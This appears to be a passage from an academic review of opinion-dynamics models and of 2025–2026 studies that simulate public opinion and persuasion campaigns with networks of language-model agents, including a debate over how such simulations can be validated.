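Experiments have produced different estimates of the power. Starnini and colleagues report that experiments supporting a power below 1 typically involve people without strong opinions, while those supporting a power above 1 involve people who already have a view. Political disputes are more like the second case, which favours a tipping point, but many of these experiments ask people to judge something they can see. In a field experiment on Twitter, researchers used bots to control how many sources exposed people to a hashtag. A threshold model explained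 the hashtag's adoption better than a model in which each exposure acts independently. This supports the idea that people count sources, at least when deciding whether to use a hashtag.

Evidence on the role of distance between opinions is also mixed. In one set of experiments, people who saw another opinion most often kept their own, less often compromised, and least often copied the other. Their choice depended on differences in confidence, not on how far apart the opinions were, which counts against bounded-confidence models. But in a survey experiment on wealth redistribution, people who felt closer to a peer were more likely to converge with them. Tests of whether distance or dislike pushes people's opinions further apart have found no reliable effect. A follow-up found weak evidence that this happens, but only where strong disagreement and ideological difference coincided.

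### Language models as the public

A newer approach uses a language model, instead of a fixed updating rule, to simulate each member of the public. The simulated people read each other's posts and write replies, so the wording of a message can matter as well as its position. In *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) used this approach to simulate a persuasion campaign.

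The study created 200 human-like agents from the histories of Reddit users, giving each a starting stance and a measure of how much that user's stance had varied. It then added 80 AI advocates that always argued against the initial majority. The discussion ran for 50 rounds, and a language model labelled each post as in favour, against or unclear.

| Topic | Side the advocates took | Agents on that side at the end, no advocates | With 80 advocates |
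|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalism | Against | 2.0% | 35.2% |
| Brexit | For | 8.0% | 29.5% |
| Abortion | Against | 7.5% | 20.0% |
| Feminism | Against | 0.0% | 0.5% |

On feminism, the advocates won over one agent in 200. He and colleagues attribute these differences to the strength of the existing consensus, which they call weak for capitalism and strong for feminism. Their figures don't fit this explanation, because without advocates more agents ended up supporting capitalism (89.4 per cent) than feminism (79.5 per cent). Perhaps the language model was less likely to write anti-feminist posts than anti-capitalist ones. That would be consistent with the rewriting tests by Tsirtsis and colleagues, in which models often turned opposition to feminism into support.

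The number of advocates mattered less than how many agents saw them. In the abortion discussion, 20 advocates among 200 agents had no detectable effect, and an effect appeared only at 40. But in a separate test with 50 agents, a single advocate raised opposition from 10.4 to 42.9 per cent when everyone could see its posts. Opposition reached 23.4 per cent when half the agents could. An advocate's effect also depends on how much attention it receives in the averaging models.

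When He and colleagues withdrew 80 advocates after ten rounds, opposition ended only 1 point higher than without them. Withdrawing them after 30 rounds left it 5.5 points higher. The researchers call the second result equivalent to keeping the advocates throughout, but their table shows a 12.5-point rise when the advocates stayed. Random variation between runs might explain the difference. The percentages for abortion, Brexit and feminism all correspond to whole numbers of agents out of 200, which suggests that each comes from a single run rather than an average of several.

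### A population with one opinion built in

Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, asked which classical rule best describes conversations between language models. They let agents argue over several types of network, converted their posts to numbers and fitted the DeGroot model, anchored averaging and versions in which agents give more weight to similar views. The most important addition was a constant pull towards an opinion b that depended on the language model and the topic:

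xᵢ(t+1) = λxᵢ(0) + βb + (1−λ−β) × (the weighted average of the opinions i hears)

where β is the strength of the pull. Including it reduced the error in predicted average opinion by up to 88 per cent.

The pull acts like a stubborn source that every agent hears, even though the researchers didn't add one. It can distort a simulated campaign by moving opinions on its own and by changing the campaign's effect. Suppose agents start at 0.5, keep a weight of 0.1 on their original opinion and feel a pull of 0.1 towards 0.8. Their average drifts to 0.65 without any campaign. A campaign source at 1 with a weight of 0.02 then raises the average by 0.032, compared with 0.083 if there were no pull. Comparing runs with and without the campaign removes the drift, but not the change in the campaign's effect.

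*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) tested persuasion in 4,400 runs with four language models, 55 policy statements and five Twitter networks of 18 to 42 agents. A lone persuader generally moved agents away from the opinion their language model gave when asked in isolation. With an opposing persuader present, average opinion ended much closer to that built-in opinion. In the two-source averaging model, the balance instead depends on the sources' shares of attention and on the population's original opinions.

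A lone persuader had less influence in the densest of the five networks, where only 22 to 52 per cent of agents moved noticeably towards the persuader, compared with 69 to 83 per cent in the sparser networks. This makes sense under averaging, since an agent with more contacts gives each one less weight. But when two persuaders competed, the first one did better in the dense network. The study set agents' starting opinions by their position in the network, so it can't fully separate the effects of density and starting opinion.

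### Does network shape matter?

*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, October 2026) and *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, October 2026) study different tasks, though their titles appear to contradict each other.

Dhayalkar tested eight open language models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters in 73,080 exchanges, measuring how much each changed its belief in true, false and uncertain claims after hearing from a peer. Between 5 and 24 per cent of the updates he analysed for this moved away from the peer's opinion, which cannot happen if agents simply average their opinions. He then used the measured rules to simulate 10,000 agents for 30 rounds. In these simulations, the network's connectivity explained none of the variation in final average belief. In groups of 12 actual language-model agents, changing the network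 shifted final belief in false claims by at most 0.11, while changing the language model shifted it by up to 0.82.

The result for connectivity is compatible with the classical DeGroot model, which also predicts that, when attention is mutual and equal, the network affects the speed of agreement but not the average opinion. The greater problem for DeGroot is that, with the two smallest language models, populations starting at 0.3 and 0.7 finished at the same opinion. Dhayalkar attributes this to small biases that add up over many exchanges. Populations of four of the eight language models came to accept false claims.

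Passaro and colleagues studied the naming game, in which agents gain by choosing the same word as their partner. They simulated up to 100,000 agents using rules extracted from four larger language models. Agreement took up to 12 times as long on the sparsest networks. However, of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, 40 usually settled on the same word regardless of the network. Both papers find that network shape rarely determines which outcome a population reaches.

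The two studies differ more on committed minorities. In the most uneven network on which Passaro and colleagues tested the naming game, the median minority needed to replace an established word was 3 per cent of agents if it held the best-connected positions, 16 per cent if placed at random and 35 per cent if placed among the least connected. Dhayalkar found that committing up to 10 per cent of agents moved average belief by at most 0.15, though it made agreement less common. A randomly placed minority of 10 per cent would often have failed in the naming game too. Dhayalkar's agents also gained nothing by agreeing, so there is no reason to expect the same threshold.

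*Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) shows that among AI agents the threshold can also depend on which of two words is already established. In populations of agents running one DeepSeek model, a committed 3 per cent could replace one emotion word with another, but reversing the change took more than 63 per cent. For some pairs of words, no minority was large enough. An attacker could sometimes get round this by first moving the population to a third word, though fewer than 10 per cent of these routes reduced the total number of committed agents needed.

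### The argument over validation

In *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) reviewed 35 papers that used interacting language models to simulate people. They argue that language models make social simulations, which were already hard to validate, even harder to validate. Researchers could read the rules of earlier simulations, but they can't see why a language model gives a particular answer, and the answer may change between runs. The models also exaggerate group stereotypes. Because their training data includes social science literature, they may reproduce a known effect from that literature when it seems to emerge from the simulated interactions.

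Larooij and Törnberg propose that, at a minimum, a test should match the simulation's purpose, use data from people, and hold up over repeated runs. Many studies fall short of this standard. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) reports that 22 of the 35 studies relied mainly on whether the behaviour seemed believable. That may be enough for generating ideas, but it is little evidence of how far a campaign would shift a country's opinion.

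In *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) accept that current simulations lack human variety and can get the right answer for the wrong reasons, but they think these problems are solvable and the method is already useful for pilot studies. They report that GPT-4 predicted 91 per cent of the variation in treatment effects across 70 US experiments, after adjusting for measurement error. In another study, agents built from interviews with 1,052 people predicted their survey answers 85 per cent as well as the people's own answers from two weeks earlier did.

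These results concern people answering on their own. A simulation of public opinion must also capture how people influence one another, and small errors in each exchange can add up, as Dhayalkar found. Predicting which messages work best is also easier than predicting how well they work. Starnini and colleagues note that language models often exaggerate experimental effects. A model that doubled every effect would still rank the messages correctly, but it would predict twice a campaign's true effect.

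*Digital Twins for Opinion Dynamics* (Berjawi, Khatoun and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the necessary test. The study copied two real Twitter networks, one discussing COVID-19 and the other the 2020 US election, and gave each agent traits taken from a real user's posts. On a scale from −1 to 1, the simulation's average error in predicting each user's later opinion was 0.15 for the first network and 0.12 for the second, less than half the error of the best classical model in both cases. But the study measured opinion by how positive or negative a user's posts sounded, and an angry post can still support a vaccine. The users' traits also contributed most to accuracy, so part of the success may come from describing people well rather than from capturing how they influence one another.

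Lack of variety among agents is a particular problem when simulating campaigns. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) reports that agents still tend to converge on an "average persona". Suppose each of 100 people will join a protest once a certain number of others have joined, and these thresholds are 0 for the first person, 1 for the second, and so on up to 99. The first person joins unprompted, the second follows, and eventually everyone takes part. If all 100 instead had the average threshold of about 50, nobody would join.

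*LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) recommends checking whether simulations reproduce important social patterns, rather than aiming mainly for exact replication or prediction. For influence campaigns, one such check would be whether a simulation reproduces the results of the basic income experiment by Velez and colleagues. The simulated public should move about 12 points after one open conversation and hardly at all after eight weeks of passing remarks.

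### Which predictions survive a change of model

Some predictions hold across the models. A source that nobody pays attention to has no effect, however many accounts it runs. When two opposed sources reach the same people, each reduces the other's effect. People and AI agents also resist a small source better when something else keeps influencing them, such as their original opinion, their friends or, for AI agents, a built-in leaning.

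Other predictions depend on a particular assumption:

| Prediction | What it requires |
|---|---|
| A source with a thousandth of everyone's attention eventually wins them all over | No anchoring, or anchors that move with opinion |
| A committed minority succeeds above a sharp threshold | People who need more than one contact's word, or who gain by matching others |
| The most extreme message moves people furthest | People who respond to distant views as readily as to close ones |
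| A small AI edit grows as posts circulate | Weak anchoring |
| A quiet bot spreads its message further than a busy one | People who stop listening to those with whom they have nothing in common |

The models are least reliable at predicting the size of a campaign's effect, because that size depends on how much people influence one another. In the feed-ranking example, this influence multiplies the direct effect by about three at λ = 0.3 and by 20 at λ = 0.05. In the Facebook voting experiment, the multiple was 5.7, but persuading a friend to vote may be much easier than changing which side they support.
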